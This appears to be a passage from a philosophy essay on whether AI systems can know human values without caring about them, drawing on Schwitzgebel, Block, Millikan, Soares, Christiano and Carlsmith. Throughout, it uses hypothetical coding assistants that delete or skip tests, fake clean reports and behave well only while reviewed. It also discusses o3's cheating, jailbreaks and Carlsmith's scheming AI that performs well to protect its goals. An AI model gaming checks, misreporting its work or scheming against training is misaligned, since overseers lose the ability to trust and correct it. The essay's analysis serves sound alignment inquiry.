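The first version doesn't distinguish between the assistants, and it doesn't apply to a new model that hasn't done any jobs yet. The second is close to the standard that Belrose and Pope set for AI training. But under the second version, if the company cancels its plan and keeps reviewing every job, Assistant B would count as caring about the tests, even though its weights haven't changed. Whether an assistant cares would then depend partly on the company's staffing. The second version also doesn't account for Assistant C, whose one bad situation is unlikely but would be a disaster.

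The third version is the most plausible, and it allows that a system could behave perfectly so far without caring, as Assistants B and C do. A deflationist of this kind can therefore still be very worried about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, are very worried and also define wanting by behavior. The third version rules out only the possibility that two systems would act alike in every possible situation while one cares and the other doesn't.

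However, "every possible situation" needs some limits. A kind person might become cruel after a brain injury, and nobody would conclude that she had never been kind. Schwitzgebel says dispositions show only when conditions are normal and nothing interferes. For example, a father who wants his daughter to do well at school won't encourage her to do homework while the house is on fire.

It isn't obvious what counts as interference with an AI. Users sometimes "jailbreak" a model by writing a prompt that gets around its training. One developer might compare this to drugging someone and say that the harmful answer reveals nothing about what the model cares about, while another might say that a jailbreak is only text and that a model that cared would have refused. The definition of a disposition doesn't settle this. Schwitzgebel takes a practical approach, in which people can set a case aside as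 abnormal if they can safely ignore the resulting error. A company that intends to leave an assistant unsupervised can't safely ignore how it behaves in those conditions.

### Spartans and actors

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", people who feel agonizing pain but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. He then imagined people who have also stopped admitting to pain, although they still think to themselves that it is unbearable. If such people are possible, then a person can be in pain without behaving in any particular way, and it is a mistake to define pain by behavior.

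Schwitzgebel answers by imagining a planet with only one small patch of water. The inhabitants have built devices that stop sugar from dissolving in it, to keep it pure. Sugar there is still soluble, because it would dissolve if the devices didn't interfere. In the same way, the super-Spartans are still disposed to scream, but their determination to hide their pain interferes. Schwitzgebel doesn't think pain is a disposition, but he uses the reply to defend his account of belief and other attitudes.

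An AI can raise the opposite problem by showing concern it doesn't have. The same reply works if the AI is pretending for a purpose. An assistant that keeps the tests only to avoid getting caught would delete them if it were certain it wouldn't be caught, so it lacks some of the dispositions that caring requires. But this reply depends on what the AI would do in situations that may never arise, so anyone who uses it has adopted the third version of the view and can no longer say that a clean record shows that an AI cares.

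Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, allows that a method actor's preparation for a part can mask his real dispositions for a while. An actor who never leaves the role is a harder case. If he plays a devoted father, wouldn't drop the part for any bribe or emergency, and would die for the children in the play, a deflationist will say that he has become a devoted father, whatever he was when he took the part. This is fairly convincing, since people do grow into roles that they first took on for other reasons.

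The view is less convincing if he despises the children the whole time and never lets it affect anything he does. A deflationist who counts only outward behavior has to say that he loves them anyway. Schwitzgebel doesn't, because he also counts a person's private thoughts and feelings, though he doubts that anyone can coherently imagine a pure case of this sort. If feelings are part of caring, though, an AI system with no conscious experience can at best be an in-between case, however well it behaves. For such systems, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for a state that has all of belief's effects on behavior but may involve no experience, though he expects that people will soon forget to pronounce the asterisk. One could talk about "caring*" in the same way.

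Millidge admits that behaviorism fails when an AI deceives people. He recommends taking the system apart and testing its parts because, he argues, a deceptive AI must have a function somewhere that ranks outcomes by its secret values. A deflationist can accept this advice, since inspecting the parts can help predict how the system will behave. But Millidge's argument that the function must be there seems to assume a separate goal module, which an entangled system may not have.

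### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objects to behaviorism about intelligence. He argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information so differently that one might be intelligent and the other might not. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. The machine talks like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies.

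The coding equivalent would be a machine that stores a conscientious programmer's response to every possible job up to some length. It never deletes a test its user wants, and it wouldn't on any job in its table. Even the third version of the deflationary view implies that this machine cares about its users. Many people would say instead that the programmer who filled in the table cared, and that the machine only looks up the responses.

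Nobody could build it, because the number of possible jobs is far too large. Block replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because behaviorists were offering a definition, and a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a response to Block, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. One clear difference in behavior is that the machine can't reply once a conversation continues past the last line stored in its finite table.

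A deflationist could also accept the strange conclusion that the machine cares. This is easier to accept if the question is whether the machine is safe, since everyone who uses it gets working software and keeps their tests, than if the question is whether it deserves thanks. Block's argument is a problem for the deflationary view as a definition of caring, but it is no reason to fear a system that would behave well in every possible situation. In practice, though, nobody can check every situation to confirm that a system would.

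### Thermostats and chess computers

Critics also complain that interpretationists attribute minds too widely. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett is sometimes willing to take the intentional stance even toward a thermostat. DeVita points out that, under this stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and that one could explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying it wants to find dust. He thinks such explanations may account for the behavior without describing anything real.

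Lederman and Mahowald's criteria rule out the simplest cases. There is no reason to give a thermostat a desire, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is no easier to use than "it turns on the heat below 20 degrees". They also mention ELIZA, an early chatbot that could fool people. Describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than giving it beliefs does, so an interpretationist can say that the people it fooled were wrong. But the same criteria seem to favor giving beliefs to Block's machine, because its table is far too big for anyone to use in making predictions.

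Interpretationists mostly accept the charge for more complicated systems, since having a desire in this sense is nothing special. Lederman and Mahowald note that "few fear superintelligent sardines", even though rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires on many philosophical views.

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way around the argument. He calls a state a quasi-desire if it meets the interpretationist's test for a desire, and he leaves open whether it is a real one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which seems to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. DeVita objects that such explanations are psychological in name only and could miss whatever states the system really has. But they are enough for many purposes. For example, an assistant with a quasi-desire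 for a clean test report will delete the tests whether or not the desire is real.

### Whether a pattern explains anything

Suppose someone asks why Assistant A kept the tests. A deflationist answers that it cares about them, but by "cares" he means that it is disposed to do things like keeping them, so the answer is nearly circular. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has made this objection to Schwitzgebel's account of belief. Identifying the inner state behind the behavior seems to explain more.

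Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief* (2020) replies that such an explanation is better only if it is true. In the early 1600s, astronomers could predict the path of Mars fairly well. Some tried to explain it with crystal spheres, magnetic chains or whirlpools of tiny globules, while the cautious ones kept to the predictions. Schwitzgebel thinks theories of how the mind stores beliefs are at a similar stage, and that it would be rash to build one into the definition of belief.

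The cautious astronomers' equations worked for the planets they had watched, but would have been little help with an object that moved in some new way. The same problem arises with assistants A, B and C, because all three descriptions fit the 10,000 identical jobs, and only something beyond that record could show which description will hold next month. Block makes a related point about describing behavior: the same movements can be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on the mental state that causes them. When Google's agent deleted a testing script, a little more behavior was enough to tell whether it was tidying up or cheating. That won't be enough for an assistant whose other motive has never had a chance to affect its behavior, and developers who want to know about that motive before they stop reviewing the assistant's work will have to look inside the network.

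## The view that caring is a job some internal state does

To find out whether the assistant cares about the tests, a functionalist would have those developers look for an internal state that works with its beliefs to push it toward edits that keep the tests. The state doesn't need its own part of the network. A laptop processor can run a spreadsheet and a music player on the same circuits, with no part of the chip reserved for music. Similarly, one set of weights might produce one state that does the job of knowing what the programmer wants and another that does the job of wanting to provide it. A network with only the first state would know what the programmer wants without caring about it, even if it had no separate goal module.

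The comparison is slightly imperfect because the laptop keeps its two programs in separate files and a network doesn't. But states can have separate effects without separate storage if they are temporary patterns of activation. Ramsey and colleagues' argument is weaker against such patterns than against lasting beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes "occurrent" attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from standing attitudes, which a network would hold in its weights.

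Functionalists and deflationists disagree about Block's lookup machine. The machine makes all the right edits, but each edit comes from its own entry in the table, and no single state helps produce many of them. A functionalist can therefore deny that the machine cares about its users without finding any fault in its behavior.

### Two kinds of list

To explain how the job of a desire differs from the job of a belief, philosophers often use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man has butter on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can fix it by correcting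 what he wrote. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's record, should change to match the world, while desires, like the shopping list, move an agent to change the world to match them.

Nobody can observe a "should" inside a network. In "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), the philosopher Michael Smith restated the difference between belief and desire in terms of what each tends to do. When someone perceives that p is false, a belief that p tends to go away, but a desire that p tends to stay and to dispose the person to make p true. Suppose the coding assistant has a state with the content "all the tests pass", and it runs the tests and three fail. If the state is a belief, it will tend to disappear when the assistant reads the results. If it persists and the assistant starts editing, it is doing the job of a desire.

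Smith's version has exceptions. A fair-weather fan stops wanting the team to win once it starts losing, and some people keep a belief whatever they see. Smith's version still explains why knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it. The assistant's information that the programmer wants the tests kept is about a desire, but it has the direction of fit of a belief. If the programmer writes that the tests are obsolete, the assistant should update that information. The information's job is to match what the programmer wants, and it can do that even if the assistant keeps no tests.

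Chalmers thinks identifying an AI's attitudes matters for safety. If researchers find that the concepts of killing and humans are active in a network, they still don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole sentence wouldn't be enough, because believing that a war has broken out is different from having a war as a goal. He wants researchers to build systems that keep a running log of an AI's attitudes as well as its concepts.

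### Three theories of desire

Direction of fit doesn't settle what a desire consists of. Desires move people to act, give them urges, and bring joy or sorrow depending on how things turn out. According to Schroeder's *Desire* (2006), philosophers who want a scientific account of desire mostly disagree about which of its features are essential and which are only typical. He describes three main answers, based on action, pleasure and learning from reward.

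The action-based or motivational theory of desire is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire. In its example, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and any warm feelings she has about tea are incidental. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that such a theory identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, so a system without feelings could have desires.

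*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which someone who desires a thing is inclined to do whatever would probably bring it about if her beliefs were true. Stalnaker also defines belief by how it helps satisfy desires, so working out either one requires assumptions about the other. If the coding assistant deletes the tests, it may want a clean report, or it may want to help and wrongly believe that the tests are obsolete. Correcting the belief and watching what the assistant does next would help distinguish these explanations.

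The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and can't act, but hope for sun and are disappointed when it rains. If they want sunshine, then wanting can't just be a disposition to act, which is a problem for this theory. On the hedonic theory, they want it because they are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to them that the sun is out.

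The hedonic theory counts against attributing desires to a machine that feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent could act purely out of duty, as Immanuel Kant described, and take no pleasure in it. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses "functional" pleasure, a state that has the causes and effects of pleasure whether or not anyone experiences it. A functionalist could relax the hedonic theory to require only this state.

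In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder favors the third answer. On his theory, wanting your team to win consists of your brain treating a win as a reward, meaning something that sets off a learning signal. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which treats action and pleasure as normal effects of desire rather than as desire itself.

This view fits language models badly, although it seems suited to reinforcement learning. Williams notes that the reward in such training is external to the model and changes the weights directly, so no state inside the model has to represent it. On this view, a coding assistant whose weights no longer change would have no desires, even if it repeatedly deleted tests. A defender might answer that models also adapt within a conversation, and that some internal state could act as a reward signal there. Williams found no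 evidence of this in the study he examined, but he suggests an experiment that could detect it.

### States that describe and direct at once

So far, belief and desire have been different states with different jobs. Millikan (1995) proposes in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that some states do both jobs at once. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. The bees don't need to combine the location with a separate desire for nectar before they go. Similarly, a parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is telling the child both what people do and what to do.

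This is the best functionalist case that knowing and caring could be inseparable. Heylighen argued that language models learn facts and values together, but his account of word selection didn't explain why a learned value would govern action. If the coding assistant represented "programmers keep their tests" in the way a child learns about peas, the same state would serve as both its knowledge of the norm and its motive to comply, so nobody could remove the motive and leave the knowledge.

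Language models probably don't hold most of their knowledge this way. Millikan observes that a purely descriptive representation is useless unless a creature can combine it with representations of its goals. A bee may not need to do that, but a language model has to use the same information for many purposes. It may need to know what programmers want to help one, to answer an exam question, or to write a thriller about a saboteur. If that information always pushed the model toward keeping the tests, it would have trouble writing the saboteur.

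A state that both describes a situation and directs action may still direct the wrong action. A practiced con artist might see that a victim treasures a ring and immediately feel drawn to exploit that attachment. This is a pushmi-pullyu state, just as the child's is, but it doesn't involve caring about the victim.

The theory behind the idea also has a problem. Millikan explains what a representation means by the job that it and the systems using it evolved or learned to do. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyus on such a theory, then all representations must be. The term "pushmi-pullyu" would then apply both to an assistant that keeps the tests and to one that only talks about keeping them, so it couldn't explain the difference between them.

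Ward (2026) offers a stricter test for the directive half. He argues that a directive representation helps explain how a system reaches the same outcome in varying conditions, so it can't be tied to one behavior. By Ward's test, a state in the coding assistant that only triggers the command to delete a file is a reflex. It would represent a goal if it also led the assistant to skip the tests when it was blocked from deleting them, and to fake the report when skipping failed. Ward concludes that people should attribute directive representations much more sparingly than they do.

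Here is how the four accounts apply to the coding assistant:

| Account | The assistant cares about the tests if | It knows but doesn't care if |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational | Some state disposes it to keep them, given its beliefs | Its knowledge shapes its answers but not its edits |
| Hedonic | It is disposed to be pleased when the tests survive | It notes their loss and isn't bothered |
| Reward-based | It treats their survival as a reward and learns from it | Their loss teaches it nothing |
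| Pushmi-pullyu | One state records the programmer's wish and moves it to comply | It has another, purely descriptive record of the wish |

An assistant that reliably keeps the programmer's tests, feels nothing and no longer learns would count as caring under the motivational account but not under the hedonic or reward-based ones. The programmer mainly wants to know what will happen to the tests, so the motivational account is the most useful one here.

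### Verdicts on language models

To determine whether language models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask two questions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first and leave the second open.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board,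 so the network also uses this information.

Nothing suggests that Othello-GPT wants to win. It learned to continue lists of moves, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out future moves in search of a victory. It has one set of weights and no goal module, and it can keep track of a game without favoring either side. A board position is much simpler than a human value, so this only illustrates how a system can use information to predict moves without also using it to try to win.

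On dispositions to act, Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models' behavior in games hints at the kind of planning that desires require. But they doubt that the models' output is stable enough for "it is pursuing a goal" to be the best explanation. If rewording a request changes what the coding assistant seems to want, it may not have wanted anything in particular.

An experiment in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* supports that doubt. When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives, the models report consistent preferences. But models in the experiment did not produce better work when given a chance to bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred. Their work did change in response to urging, role-play instructions and signs that a task was harmful. The reported preferences therefore seem to fail the motivational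 test, at least when measured by effort. The reaction to harmful tasks, however, shows that something in these models affects how they act, even if it isn't what they report.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about language agents, which are programs built around a language model. They argue that almost every theory they consider implies that such agents can have desires. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious feeling. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents each have a file of memories and goals written in ordinary English. The program feeds relevant entries to the model, which makes a plan for the day. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, visited every other resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

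These agents are close to having a goal slot. A researcher could change the sentence about the party to one about ruining it without changing what the model knows about parties. But the weights still determine what the agent does with the sentence, just as they determine what the coding assistant does with its instructions.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a stricter standard, which Millière and Buckner describe. He thinks an agent has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and has learned a coherent set of them. Most language agents don't meet this standard because they get their goals from their designers. But if training taught the coding assistant to seek clean test reports by any means, that goal comes closer to meeting it than the user's instructions do.

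Others are more willing to attribute desires to language models. Williams lists Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2026), an interpretationist account, among the works that have led philosophers to take the idea seriously. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people mean it literally when they say a model answers questions, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. Even if they are right, intending to answer a question is not the same as caring about its subject. For example, o3 gave ten correct answers when METR asked whether its plan to cheat followed the user's intention.

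### What else such a state could be

Suppose the assistant's developers look inside the network and find a pattern of activation that grows stronger whenever the assistant is about to delete a test. Williams's paper on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, gives them reasons to be careful about concluding that they have found its concern for the tests. He argues that recent studies of functional emotions and pleasure in language models haven't ruled out several other explanations of their results.

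He first separates valence from desire. Some addicts badly want a drug but get little or no pleasure from it, and in mammals wanting and liking depend on different brain networks. So the pattern in the assistant might work like discomfort without giving it much motive to stop, or it might be a motive that involves nothing like discomfort.

The pattern could also be a judgment that deleting tests is bad. Someone can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without that judgment doing the job of a feeling. The pattern could instead be a prediction that the programmer will be upset. Thinking that a friend is upset is different from being upset. Williams notes that one study found a model using the same patterns for its own character's emotions as for those of the user and of people in stories. Such a judgment or prediction would be knowledge about the programmer's values, but the assistant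 could have either and still delete the tests.

The remaining possibility is role-play. An actor whose character has broken a leg keeps track of the character's pain without feeling any. A model might play a role in this way briefly, because a user's question seems to expect it, or all the time, if the Assistant that Marks and colleagues describe is a part the network has learned to play. Some philosophers reply that the Assistant has real mental states, which belong to the character and not to the network. Williams leans the other way because the evidence suggests that a model's character depends on a fairly localized representation of who it is supposed to be. This reminds him more of someone keeping a part in mind than of an ordinary human personality.

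He accepts that a model playing a dangerous character could do a lot of damage, but he thinks the distinction still matters for safety because it changes what people should expect. If the assistant keeps the tests because it is playing a conscientious engineer, a prompt that casts it as a reckless one might change its behavior, while a motive that didn't depend on the role would remain.

Williams, following Chandra Sripada, also distinguishes a scale of value that only summarizes an agent's choices from one inside the agent that generates them. Fitting a utility function to the assistant's choices shows only that the choices are consistent. A functionalist needs to find something inside the assistant that produces those choices, and to show that it does by changing it and seeing whether the choices change.

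Looking inside a network may not settle whether it cares. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state can pass the usual tests for belief without being a belief. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. To tell acceptance from belief, one has to see whether the state changes when the situation and the stakes do. They think the same is true of desire, so even perfect access to a network's insides might not be enough without careful study of its behavior.

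### How strict the job description should be

The usual complaint about functionalism is that its supporters can define the job as loosely or as strictly as they like. Block argued in 1978 that functionalists either attribute minds to things that plainly lack them or deny minds to creatures that have them, depending on how they describe the job. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of a room at 70 degrees, in a generalized sense that doesn't require a mind. A stricter definition could require conscious pleasure, Butlin's integrated set of goals, or, following Harry Frankfurt, a desire to have the desires one has. Anyone can then reach the verdict they want about language models by choosing a definition that supports it.

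Cappelen and Dever's approach is open to this complaint. Friedman and Duede explain that Cappelen and Dever list eight features of desire and count a system as having desires if it has enough of them. The features include being disposed to act, taking pleasure in the outcome, believing it good, and having one's attention drawn to news about it. The coding assistant might have the first and last of these. No one could discover whether two out of eight is enough by examining the assistant.

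Williams calls this the specificity problem and doubts that it has one general solution. He suggests choosing a definition to suit the purpose. People who want to know whether an AI can suffer may need a demanding definition that includes feeling. Developers who are about to stop reviewing an assistant's work need to know whether some state will keep steering it toward leaving tests intact when the easy route is blocked and nobody is watching. This means giving up on a single answer to whether the assistant cares. But once the developers have specified the job they mean, their choice doesn't determine whether the network contains a state that does it.

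This loose standard also leaves a gap between knowing and caring. Chalmers's thermostat has a goal because it turns on the heat when the room is cold. A thermometer on the same wall may register the temperature more accurately, but it has no such goal because it does nothing to change the temperature. Likewise, an assistant could have excellent information about what the programmer wants, and that information could play no part in keeping the tests.

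## The view that a network without a goal module can still know and not care

Soares has written that he does not assume an AI will have a goal slot that someone might fill with the wrong goal, though critics often think the argument about AI risk needs one. He expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", so interconnected that nobody could pick out the part that holds the goal. He also predicts that goals will separate out once an AI is far more powerful than people, and that the outcome will depend on how it reflects on its own conflicting tendencies. One can accept his picture of the early systems without accepting either prediction.

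Soares sees the lack of a goal slot as part of the problem. His example is building an AI that only makes diamonds. People often respond by proposing a training method that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He objects that the AI would still have all its other tendencies. Training might similarly give the coding assistant some tendency to keep the programmer's tests, but also others that sometimes outweigh it.

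Bensinger expressed a similar view in the discussion under his genie essay. He wrote that there may be no sharp line between the part of an AI that holds its preferences and the rest, and that by "goals" he meant the outcomes a system tends to produce. The essay describes a utility function that programmers write, but he didn't think an AI's preferences had to be in one part of the system.

### Wanting as steering

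In *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behavior. An AI wants an outcome, in their sense, if it reliably steers the world toward it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether such an AI feels anything. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Soares gives an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

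Wanting of this kind comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, starts with a simple thermostat. A strip of two metals bends as the room cools and trips a switch. The thermostat keeps the house between 70°F and 74°F without storing the temperature as a number, but if the thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

The next example is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and goes in to inspect it before pulling the cricket inside. While she was inside, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she did this forty times. A wasp from another colony skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second wasp behaved more as though she wanted the cricket inside, because she changed her method when it failed. Their criterion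 resembles Ward's test for a directive representation, but they apply it to the whole animal and make no claim about her brain.

On this basis, Soares argues that an AI can't succeed at long, difficult projects without wanting something, because obstacles keep disrupting its plans and it has to keep returning to its target. He also argues, more briefly, that this target need not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control.

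When Soares wrote this, language models were poor at long projects and didn't seem to want much, and he thought these were nearly the same fact. Newer models can complete much longer software tasks. If Soares is right, they should also be harder to deflect from whatever they are pursuing, which may or may not be what the user asked for.

### Having a concept of goodness

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish knowing from caring most directly in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, where they reply to people who find emergent misalignment reassuring. These people reason that if training a model on one bad habit makes it bad in many ways, the model may have a single internal direction for goodness, and developers might be able to use it to push the model toward good behavior.

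Yudkowsky and Soares call this mildly good news but doubt that the direction matches real goodness. They cite Llama 2, which refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. They also object that an AI could have a perfect concept of goodness without being "animated by" it. Models take on different personas, and a model that describes good conduct in one context may do the opposite in another. For example, ChatGPT would say that people shouldn't egg on someone who is psychotic, and then egg on such a person itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think the important question is what drives the machinery that selects the persona.

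The ChatGPT example shows that a model's stated ethics can fail to control its behavior. It is weaker evidence for a collection of drives behind the personas, because the preceding text alone may select the persona. In that case, the model has no hidden aims and merely fails to apply what it knows. Marks and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and in either case a model can have the concept of ethical behavior without acting on it.

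### The distinction without a module

"Animated by" sounds like a claim about internal mechanisms, which is odd from writers who define wanting by behavior. A plainer distinction between knowing and caring avoids this problem and needs no goal module. A system knows a value if it can use information about the value, for example to answer questions. It cares about the value if that information governs its choices across the situations that matter.

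"Governs" must mean that information about a value leads to choices that favor it. If any influence on choices were enough, a con artist would count as caring about whatever his victim values, since he uses that information to decide how to deceive him.

One reader of Bensinger's essay imagined two machines that paint things blue. Someone then installs a button that would alter every human brain so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. Both may know how things look to people, but only the first bases its choices on that knowledge. Before the button was installed, nobody could have told the machines apart by watching them.

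A programmer could check whether a coding assistant cares about her wishes by telling it that some tests are obsolete and should be deleted. An assistant that cares will delete them, while one that merely has a habit of keeping tests will leave them in place, even though it can repeat what she said.

In the textbook agent, U determines which of the facts in P affect the agent's choices. In a trained network, the weights can determine this by connecting some information to action but not other information. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goals broadly enough to allow this, since its "internally-represented goals" include explicit reward models and any learned representations that play an analogous role.

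Deflationists can accept the restated distinction because they already agree that a system may describe a value correctly and act against it. They can treat "governs" as a prediction that the system's choices will change when its information changes. The two sides still disagree about Block's lookup machine, but that disagreement makes no practical difference.

So Soares and critics such as Belrose and Pope disagree mainly about how behavior generalizes, and less than they seem to about what caring is. Belrose and Pope expect an AI to keep doing the kinds of things its training data showed. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI that mostly does what people want in training might not do what they want at all if it got smarter. Part of this disagreement is about which situations count as "situations that matter." Assistant C, which deletes tests only if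 it has complete and permanent control of the company's computers, would satisfy someone who thinks only of ordinary working days, but it would not satisfy Soares.

A record of good behaviour may also become less informative as AI improves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully because helping serves those goals. A less capable system of this kind would reveal its goals sooner than a more capable one.

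*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behavior or by examining internal states. One difficulty is that the same behavior fits many goals. A tennis player who wins may have wanted simply to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. This makes it very hard to identify a network's one true goal, but it matters less to a programmer who wants to know whether the assistant will keep her tests when nobody reviews its work. She can compare the predictions of different descriptions without deciding which one is true.

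### Answering a question without wanting anything

Responding to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system might be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X, and would answer just as well if asked about Y. If an AI "wants" X only in the sense that it finds good ways to get X when someone asks, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. Christiano accused Soares of conflating two meanings of "want", one that follows from skill at long tasks and another that leads an AI to resist its overseers.

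One answer is that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to follow a complete plan made in advance, so the planner must stay involved to revise it as things go wrong. But a person or a simple program could ask for a new plan after every step. Another commenter replied that this combined system would want X, even if the model inside it wanted nothing.

That seems right, but it supports Christiano's view as much as Soares's. The combined system pursues X because someone typed X, which is close to having a goal slot that the user controls. Chess programs are also evidence against inferring danger too quickly from skill. A chess program adapts to whatever its opponent plays but does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. Soares grants that such a program has a little of what he calls wanting. However good its plans are, its goal doesn't extend beyond the game.

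Soares can still claim that the AI's target may differ from the one in the prompt. For example, a coding assistant that learned in training to seek clean test reports will still seek them in jobs where the user asked for something else. Christiano's objection shows that competence alone doesn't imply such a difference, so the claim would need separate evidence, such as o3's cheating.

The objection also does not show that knowing a value leads to caring about it. Christiano's question-answerer could tell a programmer which edit would please her most and tell her rival which edit would do the most damage. It is a clear example of knowing without caring, and it needs no goal module.

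### What the same network would do with more power

Soares asks what an AI would do "if it got smarter", and he seems to assume that the question has an answer. One critic replied in an online discussion that it has none for an individual neural network. Nobody can increase a network's power without changing anything else. Developers can only train again on a larger scale, and each way of doing that would produce a different network. They might add parameters and keep the same data, or increase both, and they might or might not improve the people and programs that grade the results. The critic concluded that if caring means what the network would do with more power, there is no fact about whether a present-day model cares.

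This is a good objection, and the absence of a goal slot matters here. In the genie argument, the machine's P improves while its U stays the same, so "the same agent, but smarter" has a definite meaning. In an entangled system, any training that adds knowledge may also change what the system does with it. The goals the coding assistant would have as a superintelligence may therefore depend on the training that made it one.

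Soares could avoid the problem by asking about new situations instead of greater intelligence. The same weights can run with more time, with access to more computers, or with nobody reviewing the work. The question of what the assistant would do in those situations has a definite answer, and developers could find some of it by experiment. What the next model will do also matters a great deal, but predicting that means forecasting the results of a training method, and those could be bad even if the present model cares about its users.

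### Clean and messy goals

If early AI minds are tangles, some arguments for AI risk are weaker. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether an AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He puts the chance at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods and produce a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

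In a section titled *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an AI might have goals. A cleanly goal-directed AI has a goal and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its knowledge and its planning ability. In a messy one, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations set off, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear on the distinction, and he treats it as a matter of degree.

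Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie because they walked past the jar. A bond trader may do better with gut instincts than with explicit reasoning, although the same instincts would fail her if she traded cryptocurrency. He expects AI systems around the human level to be somewhat messy too, because habits are quick and efficient. Messy systems could still seek power, as people do.

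Scheming is harder to explain in a network without a separate goal module. On one account, training turns an honest AI into a schemer through a small adjustment that redirects all its abilities toward a new goal. This is easy to imagine if the adjustment only has to rewrite a goal module. Without one, training might also have to change the AI's habits, tastes and patterns of attention, and the change might not increase reward until most of it was complete.

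Another assumption is that a schemer would do its work as well as an AI that likes the work. Carlsmith imagines two men applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys every task the job involves. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Carlsmith grants that some people, such as spies in governments they despise, do excellent work for purely strategic reasons.

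A scheming AI may behave well to stop training from changing its goals. But training keeps adjusting a network even when it performs well, and if the network's goals and skills are mixed together, adjustments to the skills may change the goals. Behaving well might then fail to protect the AI's goals.

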